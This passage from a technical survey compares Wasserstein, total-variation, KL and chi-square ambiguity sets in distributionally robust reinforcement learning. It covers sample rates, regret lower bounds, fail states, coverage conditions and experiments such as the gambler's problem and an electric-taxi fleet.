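*Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) studies this setting with a fixed radius. For Wasserstein balls, Wang, Si and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated robust value shrinks as 1/√N in all states at once, and that no method has a faster rate. The result needs Lipschitz conditions on the rewards and dynamics, but the exponent doesn't depend on m.

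The rate is also the same whether or not the adversary sees the current action before choosing the disturbance distribution. The adversary sees the action under (s,a)-rectangular sets but not under s-rectangular sets. Wang and colleagues give the example of a workshop that chooses how fast to work. If customers don't respond to that choice, an adversary who times their arrivals after seeing it would make the workshop too cautious.

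They also cover a family of divergences with a parameter k above 1, where k = 2 gives the chi-square divergence. The rate is 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor, when k is at least 2, and a slower N^(−(k−1)/k) when k is below 2. At k = 1.25, halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

Total variation isn't in this family, but its dual formula also suggests a 1/√N rate, because the sampling error in an average of capped values is of that order in any dimension. The formula also requires the lowest possible next value, which the designer can calculate from f and the range of possible disturbances. So for a fixed radius, neither distance seems to give a faster learning rate.

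### Which balls can contain the truth

If the disturbance has a continuous distribution, the N observed values have probability 0 under it and probability 1 under the empirical distribution. The total-variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1 for every N, so a total-variation ball around the empirical distribution contains the true distribution only if its radius is 1.

The Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions shrinks as the number of samples N grows. For a disturbance distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the average order-1 distance is about 0.31/√N, which is 0.031 with 100 samples and 0.0031 with 10,000. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) contrasts Wasserstein distance with total variation and the KL divergence on this point.

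The Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) proves that, for distributions with light enough tails, the rate is 1/√N in one dimension, 1/√N times a logarithmic factor in two, and N^(−1/m) in m ≥ 3 dimensions. Weed and Bach show that N^(−1/m) is exact for m-dimensional distributions when m ≥ 3. If a unit cube is divided equally among N sample points, each point's region has volume 1/N and is about N^(−1/m) wide. A typical point of the cube is about that far from the nearest sample, so turning the true distribution into the empirical one requires moving probability at least that far.

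| Dimension m | Data needed to halve the radius | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The rate depends on the dimension of the set on which the disturbances fall. If a single gust strength determines all ten components of a disturbance through a smooth function, the disturbances lie on a curve and the one-dimensional rate applies.

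### Why a policy can be learned faster than a distribution

One of the test functions that define the order-1 Wasserstein distance is the distance from a point to its nearest sample. This function averages 0 under the empirical distribution and about N^(−1/m) under the true one, so it alone produces the slow rate.

A planner needs only the average next value for each state and action. The true value function v doesn't depend on which disturbances the designer observed, so the typical error in its average over N samples is its standard deviation divided by √N, in any dimension. If the standard deviation is 1, reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 100 samples. Reducing the Wasserstein distance to 0.1 in ten dimensions takes about 10 billion, ignoring constants.

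Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of each kind for the policy that is optimal under the empirical model, with no ambiguity set. Both bounds hold when the rewards are bounded and Lipschitz in the state and γL < 1, where L limits the factor by which f can increase the distance between neighbouring states.

- If f is also Lipschitz in the disturbance, and the disturbance's tails are light enough, the expected loss shrinks at the Wasserstein rate, which is N^(−1/m) for m above 2.
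- If the states and actions lie in closed, bounded regions and f is Lipschitz in the state and action jointly, the expected loss shrinks as 1/√N for every m.

The faster rate is possible because the planner needs only one average for each state-action pair, and neighbouring pairs have similar averages. But the bound grows quickly with the horizon. With L = 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples by about a million, compared with a thousand in the finite case.

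When f is unknown but the disturbance is additive, the designer can fit the dynamics to data and treat the residuals as disturbances. Zhou and colleagues show that the bound then gains a term proportional to the largest error in the fitted dynamics. For average reward, their direct argument gives a 1/√N rate only for one-dimensional states, because the bound also involves the value function of the estimated model, which depends on the sample. They leave the general case open.

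The same reasoning suggests that a ball needn't contain the true distribution to give a safe estimate. The estimate is safe if the worst-case average lies below the true average, which happens once the adversary's penalty exceeds the sampling error. Suppose the value of the next state falls at its steepest rate K along the moves the adversary makes, and the disturbance has standard deviation σ. A ball of radius ρ then gives a penalty of ρK, and the sampling error is at most about Kσ/√N, so a radius of 2σ/√N covers two standard errors in any dimension. With 10,000 samples that radius is 0.02σ, while the radius needed to contain the true distribution in ten dimensions is about 0.4, ignoring constants. A total-variation ball can also be safe without containing the true distribution. But this calculation doesn't give a full guarantee, because it assumes a fixed value function, while the robust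 value function is computed from the same data as the ball.

### What a calibrated radius guarantees

Ramani derives guarantees from general conditions on the distance, so one proof covers many ambiguity sets. The proof requires bounded, continuous rewards, a continuous f, and compactness of both the action set and the set of distributions.

Convergence requires that distributions close in the chosen distance also give similar averages for all bounded Lipschitz functions. If this holds and the radius shrinks to zero as the data grow, the robust value and the robust policy's true value both converge to the best true value with probability 1. Total variation meets this condition even when the disturbance is continuous. The ball never has to contain the true distribution, because the empirical distribution approaches the true one in those averages and the shrinking ball stays close to the empirical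 distribution.

Ramani's proof of a guarantee at a finite sample size requires that, for every confidence level, some radius below the largest possible distance gives a ball that contains the true distribution with that confidence. The policy's true value is then at least its robust value in every state, with the same confidence. Total variation cannot meet this requirement when the disturbance is continuous, because the ball would need a radius of 1, which is the largest possible distance.

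| Distance | Values converge as the radius shrinks | Cases in which the ball contains the truth with chosen confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | yes | finitely many disturbance values |
| KL, chi-square | yes | approximate version only |
| Order-1 Wasserstein | yes | light-tailed disturbances in any dimension |

If the disturbance has K possible values, a standard bound gives a total-variation radius of

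½ √(K/N) + √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

for confidence 1−β. With 100 values and 95% confidence, this is 0.62 for 100 samples and 0.062 for 10,000.

For Wasserstein distance in three or more dimensions, once N is large enough, the radius is

( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/m).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails of the unknown distribution, so the formula shows how the radius shrinks but doesn't give the designer a value to use. Raising the confidence level widens the radius only modestly, by 27% when going from 95% to 99.9% with c₁ = 2 and m = 3.

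Accuracy is much more expensive. Ramani also bounds the number of samples that make the robust policy's loss at most ε while its robust value remains a safe estimate. With rewards between 0 and 1 that change by at most C per unit of distance, f Lipschitz with constant L in both the state and the disturbance, and γL below 1, the Wasserstein bound grows as

(2Δ/ε)^m, where Δ = 1/(1−γ)² + C/((1−γ)(1−γL)).

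For γ = 0.9 and C = L = 1, Δ is 200. Keeping the loss to 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, then requires about 64 million samples in three dimensions and 10²⁶ in ten, ignoring constant factors. Δ includes its first term because the proof has to work for every distance. A Lipschitz argument for Wasserstein distance alone would drop that term, halving Δ and dividing the sample counts by 8 and 1,024, but ten dimensions would still require about 10²³ samples. Zhou and colleagues' 1/√N result avoids this exponent but gives no safe estimate of the policy's value.

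### Why the empirical model alone isn't safe

If a planner skips the ambiguity set and trusts the empirical model, its predictions can be too optimistic about half the time, however much data it has. In Ramani's example of this, a decision maker chooses once between two actions, and a fair coin determines the cost. The first action costs 12 or 2, an average of 7. The second costs 8 or 4, an average of 6, so it is the better choice.

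If a share p̂ of the observed tosses was favourable, the empirical model predicts costs of 12 − 10p̂ and 8 − 4p̂. Whenever p̂ is above one half, the predicted cost of the chosen action is lower than its true cost. This happens exactly half the time with an odd number of tosses, and less often with an even number, because the prediction is correct when the tosses split evenly. The prediction is safe, meaning no lower than the true cost, 75% of the time with two tosses, which is the highest rate for any sample size, and 54% of the time with 100.

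A total-variation radius of 0.1 corrects this for 100 tosses. The adversary can lower the favourable probability by 0.1, which raises the predicted cost of the second action by 0.4 and that of the first by 1. The prediction is then safe 98% of the time. Adding 0.4 to the empirical prediction would work equally well here, so the example shows that a planner needs a safety margin, but not that the margin has to come from an ambiguity set.

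### Data from a different system

A radius set from data covers only sampling error. It does not cover differences between the data and deployment, such as when disturbances are measured in a wind tunnel but the drone will fly outdoors. Ramani bounds the loss in such cases by the sum of a term that shrinks with the radius and a term proportional to the difference between the two disturbance distributions, which does not change with sample size.

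The designer can allow for both errors by adding two radii, because the distance from the empirical distribution to the outdoor one is at most the sampling distance plus the distance between the tunnel and outdoor distributions. If the sampling radius is 0.02 metres per second and an engineer thinks the outdoor distribution is within 0.3 metres per second of the tunnel distribution, a Wasserstein radius of 0.32 covers both errors. Under total variation, the sampling distance for a continuous disturbance is already 1, the maximum, so the designer has to change the nominal model first.

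### Binning, smoothing and parametric models

The simplest way to use total variation here is to divide the possible disturbances into bins and count how many observations fall in each. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution whose bin probabilities lie within total variation ρ of the observed shares, and the formula for K values gives the radius, with K as the number of bins. With ten bins along each axis, three dimensions need 1,000 bins, and 10,000 samples give a radius of 0.17 at 95% confidence. Ten dimensions need 10 billion bins, and the same number of samples gives a radius far above 1, the maximum possible total variation distance.

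Bins also introduce error because the set does not limit where in a bin the probability lies. The adversary can use the worst point in each bin, which can add an error of up to the Lipschitz constant times the bin's width. With 10-centimetre bins, a 5-centimetre error in the landing point has a total-variation distance of 0 if both points share a bin and 1 if a boundary separates them.

Zhou and colleagues bin the states instead, which lets them learn the transition probabilities without knowing f. A simulator returns N₀ next states for each of M bins and each action. The expected loss of the policy that is optimal for the binned model is at most a constant times

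(width of the widest bin) + √(ln(MA)/N₀).

With fixed bins, the second term shrinks as 1/√N₀ and the first remains. Shrinking both requires the total number of samples to grow as A/ε^(m+2) for m-dimensional states, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes 32 times as much data for m = 3 and 4,096 times for m = 10. Learning from a single run of the system is harder, because the run has to visit every bin often enough. Even if the visits are spread about evenly, halving the loss takes 256 times as much data for m = 3 and about 4 million times for m = 10. At a fixed accuracy, then, sample complexity gets worse with dimension. Zhou and colleagues remark that it improves, which holds for a fixed number of bins, because wider bins make precise probabilities less useful.

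Smoothing replaces each observed disturbance with a small bump of probability, so the nominal model becomes continuous and its total-variation distance from the true distribution can fall below 1. Narrow bumps leave most of the space between samples empty, while wide ones blur the distribution. If the true standard deviation is 1 centimetre and each bump has a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, the smoothed model has a standard deviation of about 1.12 centimetres. For densities with two bounded derivatives, the textbook rate in total variation is N^(−2/(m+4)) for N samples in m dimensions, so halving the distance takes about 11 times as much data in three dimensions and 128 times as much in ten. Smoothing fails if some exact value has positive probability, such as when a blocked sensor returns zero in 5% of readings. The smoothed model gives that value probability 0, so the total-variation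 distance can't fall below 0.05.

A parametric model restricts the disturbance to a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters, such as the normal distributions. Both distances between the estimated and true distributions can then shrink as 1/√N. Suppose ten independent normal components have known standard deviations of 1 and the designer estimates only their means. With 10,000 samples, the error in the estimated mean vector and the order-1 Wasserstein distance are both about 0.03, and the total-variation distance is about 0.013. Zhou and colleagues show that parametric models also give a 1/√N rate for average reward, provided the parameter estimates improve at that rate and small changes in the parameters cause proportionally small changes in Wasserstein distance.

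If the fitted family is wrong, the ambiguity set can miss the true distribution. Suppose the wind is normal with standard deviation 1 on 99% of steps and is a gust of strength 10 in either direction on the other 1%. A fitted normal distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and gives a gust at least that strong a probability of about one in a trillion. Its total-variation distance from the true distribution levels off at about 0.17 as N grows, so a ball whose radius comes from the 1/√N formula eventually excludes the true distribution.

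## Learning by interaction when the worst case is never visited

A simulator lets the learner try actions in any state, including states that ordinary operation never reaches. A warehouse robot that learns on the job starts each run at its dock and sees only the states that follow. If nothing in the warehouse ever pushes it off a ramp, it gets no practice at recovering from a fall. The adversary may still push it off, and the policy's robust value then depends on how well the robot recovers.

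Theorists study this problem in episodes of H steps, all of them in the nominal environment. Before episode k, the learner picks a policy πₖ using everything it has seen so far. Its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ [ best robust value − robust value of πₖ ],

with the sum over k from 1 to K and both values taken from the starting state. Regret doesn't count reward lost during training, because the worst-case model never operates then. It adds up how far each policy falls short of the best guarantee. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall goes to zero, and a policy drawn at random from those already played is eventually close to the best. If regret grows in proportion to K, the learner never gets there.

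### Two states and two actions

Lu, Zhong and colleagues prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) that, under total variation, there are problems on which every algorithm incurs regret of the second kind. Their example resembles the pair of problems used to prove the simulator lower bound, but it lasts three steps and starts in the good state. Under the nominal model, the learner stays in that state and earns 1 per step whatever it does. The two versions again differ only in which action is more likely to lead back from the bad state, where the reward is 0.

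Suppose the chances of recovery are 0.9 and 0.5, and ρ = 0.1. Working backwards from the last step gives the robust values:

- At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
- At step 2, the good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The bad state is worth 0.8 with the better action and 0.4 with the worse one, because the adversary takes 0.1 off either chance.
- At step 1, the adversary sends the process to the bad state with probability 0.1. The good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 with the better action and 2.75 with the worse one.

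Choosing the wrong action in the bad state therefore reduces the return by 0.04 per episode. The learner never visits that state, so its data look the same in both versions and it can only guess. Whatever it does, its regrets in the two versions add up to 0.04 per episode, so in at least one version it loses 0.02 or more per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, that loss is at least 200, and it keeps growing at the same rate with more episodes. In general, the loss is proportional to ρK. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes, where the loss is proportional to ρHK.

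With a simulator, about 20 samples of each action from the bad state would almost certainly settle the question. The obstacle is reaching that state. Even if the good state led to it with probability 2^(−H), the learner would need a number of episodes exponential in H. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues claimed regret of order √K for total variation, but Lu and colleagues report essential errors in its proofs, as does *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

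### Fail states

Learning becomes possible again if the worst state is one where decisions don't matter. Such a state, called a fail state, earns zero reward, the lowest possible, and under the nominal model leads only to itself or other fail states. Its robust value is therefore zero under every policy.

A fail state helps because the worst-case average under total variation depends on states outside the nominal support only through the term ρ × min v. With a fail state that term is zero, and the rest depends only on next states that the nominal model can produce. He et al. describe the same effect in terms of visits. The adversary moves probability only into fail states, so no other next state becomes more likely than it was under the nominal model. A state that the learner rarely sees in training is then also rare in the worst case, so mistakes there matter little.

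Lu and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that the lowest optimal robust value is zero. This can hold without a fail state, for example when the adversary can block the only way out of a state with no reward.

The assumption suits tasks in which a crash ends the run and forfeits all later reward. Lu and colleagues apply it to a model of a shop that enters an emergency state for the rest of the episode if its unfilled orders pass a threshold. It doesn't suit a machine that someone repairs, because how well the machine recovers then matters. The choice of rewards can also make the assumption fail. If a robot receives a negative reward for using energy at every step and zero reward after a crash, the crash isn't the worst outcome under those rewards.

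A designer can't avoid the problem by adding an imaginary fail state. The addition is harmless without an adversary, as Lu and colleagues note, but with one it changes the problem being solved. In the two-state example, the adversary would send the process to the fail state instead of the bad one, and the starting value would fall from 2.79 to 2.71. The action in the bad state would no longer affect that value, which would remove the regret but also any protection against the recoverable failure.

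When the condition does hold, the method of Lu and colleagues keeps counts of observed transitions and solves the robust Bellman equation on the estimated model. It adds a bonus to the value of state-action pairs it has seldom tried, which draws the learner towards them. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter only for small K, its regret is at most

√( min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SAK ).

At ρ = 0 this matches the best possible rate for ordinary online learning. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, reaching a given ε takes a tenth as many episodes as in the ordinary problem, for the same reason as with a simulator.

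### Coverage in place of fail states

He et al. replace the fail state with a condition on the nominal environment. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state at that step under the policy's worst-case model by the same probability under the nominal model. The largest such ratio, C, measures how much more often a policy can visit a state in the worst case than in training.

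In the two-state example, C is infinite. If the good state instead moves to the bad one 1% of the time under the nominal model, then with ρ = 0.1 the worst-case rate is 11%, which is 11 times the nominal rate, so C = 11. If the nominal rate is 0.01%, C is 1,001. For total variation, He et al. prove regret of at most √(C S³AH⁴K) and a lower bound of order √(CK), so the dependence on C and K is the best possible. A larger radius tends to raise C, and with it the regret bound, whereas with fail states a larger radius makes learning easier.

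A bounded ratio is sufficient but not necessary. If training never reaches a fail state, C is infinite, but the learner can still succeed because that state's value is known in advance.

The same obstacle is larger with several agents. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give each agent its own ambiguity set and define regret as the most any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. Without further assumptions, the regret under total variation is at least proportional to ρK times the smaller of H and the number of joint actions. Assuming fail states for every agent, they obtain the bound of Lu and colleagues with the number of joint actions in place of A. This bound grows quickly as agents are added, since five robots with ten actions each already have 100,000 joint actions.

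When the state space is too large for a table, the learner has to choose value functions from a class, such as those a neural network can represent. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace S and A with the "robust Bellman–Eluder dimension", which roughly counts how many distinct kinds of error in the robust Bellman equation the learner can still run into. They present this as removing the need for coverage ratios, but they assume that every model in the set stays within the nominal support, which total variation satisfies only with an extra condition. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, extend the approach to two opposing players and use explicit coverage conditions to connect the training data with worst-case play.

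### Sets that keep the support

The two-state example doesn't apply to KL and chi-square sets. These sets exclude next states with zero nominal probability, so the adversary can't move the agent out of the good state. The adversary can still make a long run of unfavourable transitions likely if each one has positive nominal probability.

Suppose a process reaches a critical state only by losing 100 fair coin tosses in a row. In that state, one action gives a final reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A single win leads instead to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. With a chi-square radius of 1, or a KL radius of 0.69, the adversary can make every toss a loss, so the worst-case process always reaches the critical state. The learner, whose tosses are fair, reaches it about once in 10³⁰ episodes and has to guess between the two actions until then.

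Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, state that about H⁵(1+ρ)SA/ε² samples are enough under chi-square sets, with no structural assumptions. For this chain and ε = ¼, that is about 10¹⁴ samples, far too few to see the critical state even once. The bound therefore can't hold in general without some coverage condition. He et al. include C in their bounds for both sets and prove that C can be exponentially large for both.

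The KL bound in the same paper is consistent with the example only because it contains a factor of e^(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10. Farhat and colleagues have the same factor and suggest replacing it with one over the smallest positive transition probability. This replacement does not work in general, because the smallest such probability in the chain is one half, which would make the factor only 2.

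The table gives the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best robust value, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The definition of p_min is unchanged.

| Ambiguity set | Condition | Sufficient number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | none | no finite number in general |
| Total variation | lowest robust value is zero | min{H, 1/ρ} H²SA/ε² |
| Total variation | finite C | C S³AH⁴/ε² |
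| Chi-square | finite C | (1+√ρ)² C S³AH⁴/ε² |
| KL | finite C, known p_min | (1 + H√S/(ρ p_min))² C SAH²/ε² |
| Order-1 Wasserstein | none | no finite number in general |

### Whether Wasserstein distance escapes

The last row follows directly from the example of Lu and colleagues. When all states are at distance 1 from each other, the order-1 Wasserstein ball is the total-variation ball, so the lower bound also applies here. With only two states, it applies for any ground distance, because a Wasserstein radius of ρ is the same as a total-variation radius of ρ/D when the states are D apart. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, the unavoidable regret is 0.02 per episode at D = 1 and 0.002 at D = 10. A larger distance reduces the regret per episode, but total regret still grows in proportion to K.

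Fail states also help less here, because the adversary chooses the steepest fall in value per unit of distance rather than the lowest value. Suppose the example had a fail state 100 metres from the good state, with the bad state 1 metre away. Moving to the bad state would lower the value by 1.1 per metre, while moving to the fail state would lower it by only 0.019 per metre. The adversary would therefore still use the bad state, and the learner would still have to guess that state's value.

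A distance between states helps when nearby states call for similar actions. Suppose the learner has found the best action in every state it visits and elsewhere copies the action from the nearest visited state. Let rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and let the next-state distributions of two states be at most half as far apart as the states. With γ = 0.9, the optimal robust value then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.8. Copying an action from a state at distance x therefore loses at most 3.6x. With an order-1 Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the adversary can keep the process an average of at most 0.02 away from visited states, because each step halves the gap and adds at most 0.01. The total loss is at most 9 × 3.6 × 0.02, or about 0.65 out of a possible 10. Total variation gives no similar limit, because the adversary can send the process to a state unlike any in the data.

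The loss of 0.65 may recur in every episode, so this result limits the damage but doesn't prove that the agent learns. It also depends on dynamics that pull neighbouring states together. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that a positive Wasserstein radius makes the robust value Lipschitz even when the dynamics push states apart so fast that the earlier limit on its steepness no longer applies. A learner needs this kind of smoothness to judge states it hasn't visited. It can be missing under KL sets, because when the dynamics are deterministic the adversary can't change them and the robust value equals the ordinary one.

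However, their constant grows as 1/ρ. For order 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, their argument bounds it by the slope of the reward plus γL/((1−γ)ρ), where L is the factor by which distances can grow in one step. With γ = 0.9, L = 1.2, ρ = 0.1 and a reward slope of 1, the bound is 109. The values of two states 0.1 apart could then differ by the whole range of values, so knowing one is little help in estimating the other.

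There seems to be no published regret bound for Wasserstein sets under any coverage condition, and no proof that one is impossible. The closest results answer other questions:

- *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) proves that the estimated action values converge on finite problems, but convergence in the limit doesn't give a regret rate.
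- *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) gives rates for data that arrive one observation at a time. Its decisions don't affect which data come next, so no state can go unvisited.
- Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, cover total-variation, chi-square and Wasserstein sets with a tree search whose value estimate at the root has an error of order 1/√n after n simulated runs.

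The tree search comes nearest to learning by interaction, but it is "online" only in the sense that it plans with a simulator while choosing an action. Each run draws its next states from the nominal model, and the key lemma assumes that the value estimates for all relevant next states converge. In the two-state example, a search from the good state never expands the bad state, so the bad state's value estimate never improves. The theorem doesn't show how to learn about states that only the adversary reaches.

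If only the distribution of disturbances is unknown, as in much of the theory for continuous states, the learner can work out what would happen in the bad state without going there. This is true for both Wasserstein and total-variation distance.

### What logged data must cover

Recorded data can be more useful than fresh interaction if some of the records begin in unusual states. In the two-state example, a few dozen records from the bad state, split between the two actions, are enough to choose the recovery action, while even a million runs from the good state don't help. A company that keeps its breakdown and repair logs may learn a robust policy that its robots could not have learned from normal operation.

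For ordinary learning, it is enough to have good data on the states and actions that the best policy visits. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) gives a guarantee under this condition using ambiguity sets, including Wasserstein ones, but the sets guard against gaps in the data. The policy still runs in the environment that produced the data.

If the environment may change, the records also have to cover what the best robust policy would meet under the other models in the set. For total variation, Lu and colleagues cite a bound of C_rob H⁴S²A/ε², where the coefficient C_rob grows as this coverage gets worse. The states that matter depend on the set:

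- Under total variation, the data must include the worst state anywhere and the states that follow it. With a fail state, records from the nominal paths are enough.
- Under Wasserstein distance, they must include low-valued states near the nominal paths, such as the foot of a ramp, and the recovery from them. A distant disaster also matters if it is bad enough to justify the cost of reaching it.
- Under KL and chi-square sets, they need only include states that the nominal model can reach, but unlikely paths need far more records than their nominal frequency suggests.

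A designer who knows the ground distance can therefore choose where to collect data, for instance by starting some runs at the foot of the ramp. Under total variation, the designer knows only to look for the worst state, which may be hard to identify before anyone has visited it.

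## What experiments show about the policies

Xu and colleagues compared the policies directly on the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise small enough to solve without a neural network. This comparison can show whether the two distances lead to different behaviour, which bounds on lost value and sample counts don't show.

### One game, four ambiguity sets

A gambler with a balance between 0 and 50 dollars can bet on up to 50 coin flips. On each flip, the gambler wins or loses the stake, which can't exceed the balance or the amount still needed to reach 50. The reward is 1 for reaching 50 and 0 for going bankrupt.

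The best stake depends on whether the coin favours the gambler. Suppose a gambler has $25, wants to reach $50 and has no limit on flips. With a heads probability of 0.6, betting one dollar at a time succeeds in 99.996% of games, while staking everything at once succeeds in 60%. With a heads probability of 0.4, the one-dollar strategy succeeds in only 0.004% of games, and staking everything succeeds in 40%. A gambler who fears an unfavourable coin should therefore make large bets, because the coin's bias has less effect over fewer flips. Xu and colleagues call this the conservative strategy.

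They trained policies with total-variation, Wasserstein, chi-square and Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets, all with a radius of 0.2, and tested them on coins with other biases. The results depended on the training coin:

- With a training bias below 0.5, all four robust policies and the non-robust policy found the conservative strategy.
- With a bias moderately above 0.5, the non-robust policy switched to small bets, while all four robust policies stayed conservative.
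- With a bias of 0.7, the four robust policies behaved differently from one another.
- With a bias far above 0.5, all four made the same bets as the non-robust policy.

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether each ambiguity set contains a coin with a bias below 0.5. They describe the non-robust policy for a favourable coin as betting one dollar per flip, but that is the best strategy only when there is no limit on flips. With 50 flips and a bias of 0.6, betting one dollar per flip raises the balance from 25 to 50 only about 2% of the time, so the optimal policy must use larger bets as the flips run out.

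A separate test varied the radius of the Wasserstein set from 0.05 to 0.3, using a training coin with a bias of 0.6 and 1,000 samples per state-action pair. Policies trained with small radii performed much like the non-robust one. Larger radii gave higher winning rates on coins with a bias of 0.5 or less, but the non-robust policy remained the best at 0.6.

### Which coins each ball admits

The description of the experiment does not give the ground distance or the order of the Wasserstein set, and two natural choices of distance lead to very different sets. If all balances are at distance 1 from each other, the order-1 Wasserstein set is the total-variation set. If the distance is the difference in dollars, the two outcomes of a bet with stake b are 2b apart. Moving probability m from winning to losing then produces an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 2bm, so a radius of ρ can lower the heads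 probability by at most ρ/(2b).

The table shows the lowest heads probability in each set at a radius of 0.2, assuming the adversary can change only the coin's bias.

| Ambiguity set | Training bias 0.6 | Training bias 0.7 | Training bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chi-square | 0.38 | 0.495 | 0.62 |
| KL | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein in dollars, stake 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
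| Order-1 Wasserstein in dollars, stake 5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein in dollars, stake 25 | 0.596 | 0.696 | 0.796 |

At 0.7, only the KL set reaches well below 0.5. The total-variation set ends exactly at a fair coin, where small and large bets do equally well with unlimited flips. With 1,000 samples, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 0.014, so sampling noise can determine whether the estimated total-variation or chi-square set includes an unfavourable coin. This may explain some of the disagreement at 0.7.

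The rest comes largely from the sizes of the balls. A coin has one unknown probability, so the total-variation, chi-square and KL sets are each a range of biases. At a training bias of 0.7, a total-variation radius of 0.2, a chi-square radius of 0.19 and a KL radius of 0.087 would all give a lower limit of 0.5, and hence the same worst case for every bet. The game therefore can't show how the three sets differ in shape.

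It could reveal one for a Wasserstein set measured in dollars, because the lower limit depends on the stake. At a training bias of 0.6, the adversary can make one-dollar bets fair but hardly affects large ones. From a balance of 25 with no limit on flips, the guaranteed chance of reaching 50 is 50% with one-dollar stakes, 83% with five-dollar stakes and just under 60% with a single bet of 25. A medium stake does best, unlike under the other sets. Xu and colleagues report that all four policies were conservative in the second case above, so their Wasserstein set may have used a different distance.

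As defined, the total-variation set lets the adversary send the gambler from any balance straight to bankruptcy with probability 0.2 on every flip. A gambler who bets one dollar at a time from 25 needs at least 25 flips, and would avoid bankruptcy for that long less than 0.4% of the time. Staking everything would therefore be far better than small bets, even with a very favourable coin. Yet the total-variation policy matched the non-robust one in the last case, so the code probably allowed only changes to the coin's bias. That restriction would remove the sudden jumps that distinguish total variation from Wasserstein distance.

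### A test in which every set gives the same policy

The average-reward experiments in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* also cover all four kinds of set, but they measure estimation error. The first experiment uses three states. The starting state gives no reward and leads to one of two good states with probability 1−p on each step. In a good state, staying gives a reward of 1 and switching to the other good state gives 5/6. The tests use p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with 10 to 100,000 samples per state-action pair and 30 trials at each sample size.

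On a log-log plot of error against the number of samples n, an error proportional to 1/√n has a slope of −0.5. The measured slopes were between −0.503 and −0.464. A larger test with 20 states and 30 actions gave slopes between −0.527 and −0.490. Using a hundred times as many samples cuts the error to a tenth at a slope of −0.5, and to about an eighth at −0.464.

These slopes support the predicted learning rate but provide no evidence about the effect of the set's geometry, because the Wasserstein set was itself a total-variation set of radius 0.01. In the three-state problem, the two good states are interchangeable, so staying put is the best policy under the nominal model and all the (s,a)-rectangular sets. The sets change only the predicted reward. For p = 0.5, the robust average reward is 0.80 under the total-variation set and 0.98 under the Wasserstein set, entirely because the Wasserstein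 set is smaller.

### Electric taxis in New York

Nguyen and colleagues tested a Wasserstein-trained policy on a much larger problem, a simulated fleet of 1,000 electric taxis. They trained it on 24 days of New York trip records and tested it on the other 7 days. The test days had their own demand patterns, but the researchers added no disturbances such as storms or road closures.

Any of the system's components could have produced its large lead over the competing methods, so Nguyen and colleagues also removed one component at a time.

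| Version | Net profit | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | $1.22 million | 6.95 days |
| Without the Wasserstein set | $1.18 million | 5.75 days |
| With the map-based distance replaced by a plain one | $1.14 million | 5.97 days |
| Without the optimiser that keeps actions feasible | $0.66 million | 1.02 days |

The optimiser accounts for most of the advantage. Adding the Wasserstein set raised profit by $40,000, or about 3%, and lengthened training by about a fifth. Nguyen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the profit increase could be due to chance.

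The version with the plain distance earned less profit than the version with no ambiguity set. A poor ground distance may be worse than no ambiguity set, which would support the main objection to Wasserstein sets. The lower profit may instead come from a badly sized set, because both Wasserstein versions used the same numerical radius, so changing the distance also changed the size of the set.

The experiment didn't include a total-variation version of the system, so it can't show which distance suits taxi dispatch. The results also include only one total profit figure for each version, so they can't show whether a robust policy earns slightly less on most days and much more on a bad one.

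### What a control benchmark can establish

Continuous-control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk, are closer to the problems that motivate Wasserstein sets. Xu and colleagues leave them out because their method needs a finite table of states. Hafsi and colleagues include one such task. They also compare their results with exact solutions on finite problems, but this tests only the training method. Testing the effect of the choice of distance would require training a second policy in the same way on a total-variation set.

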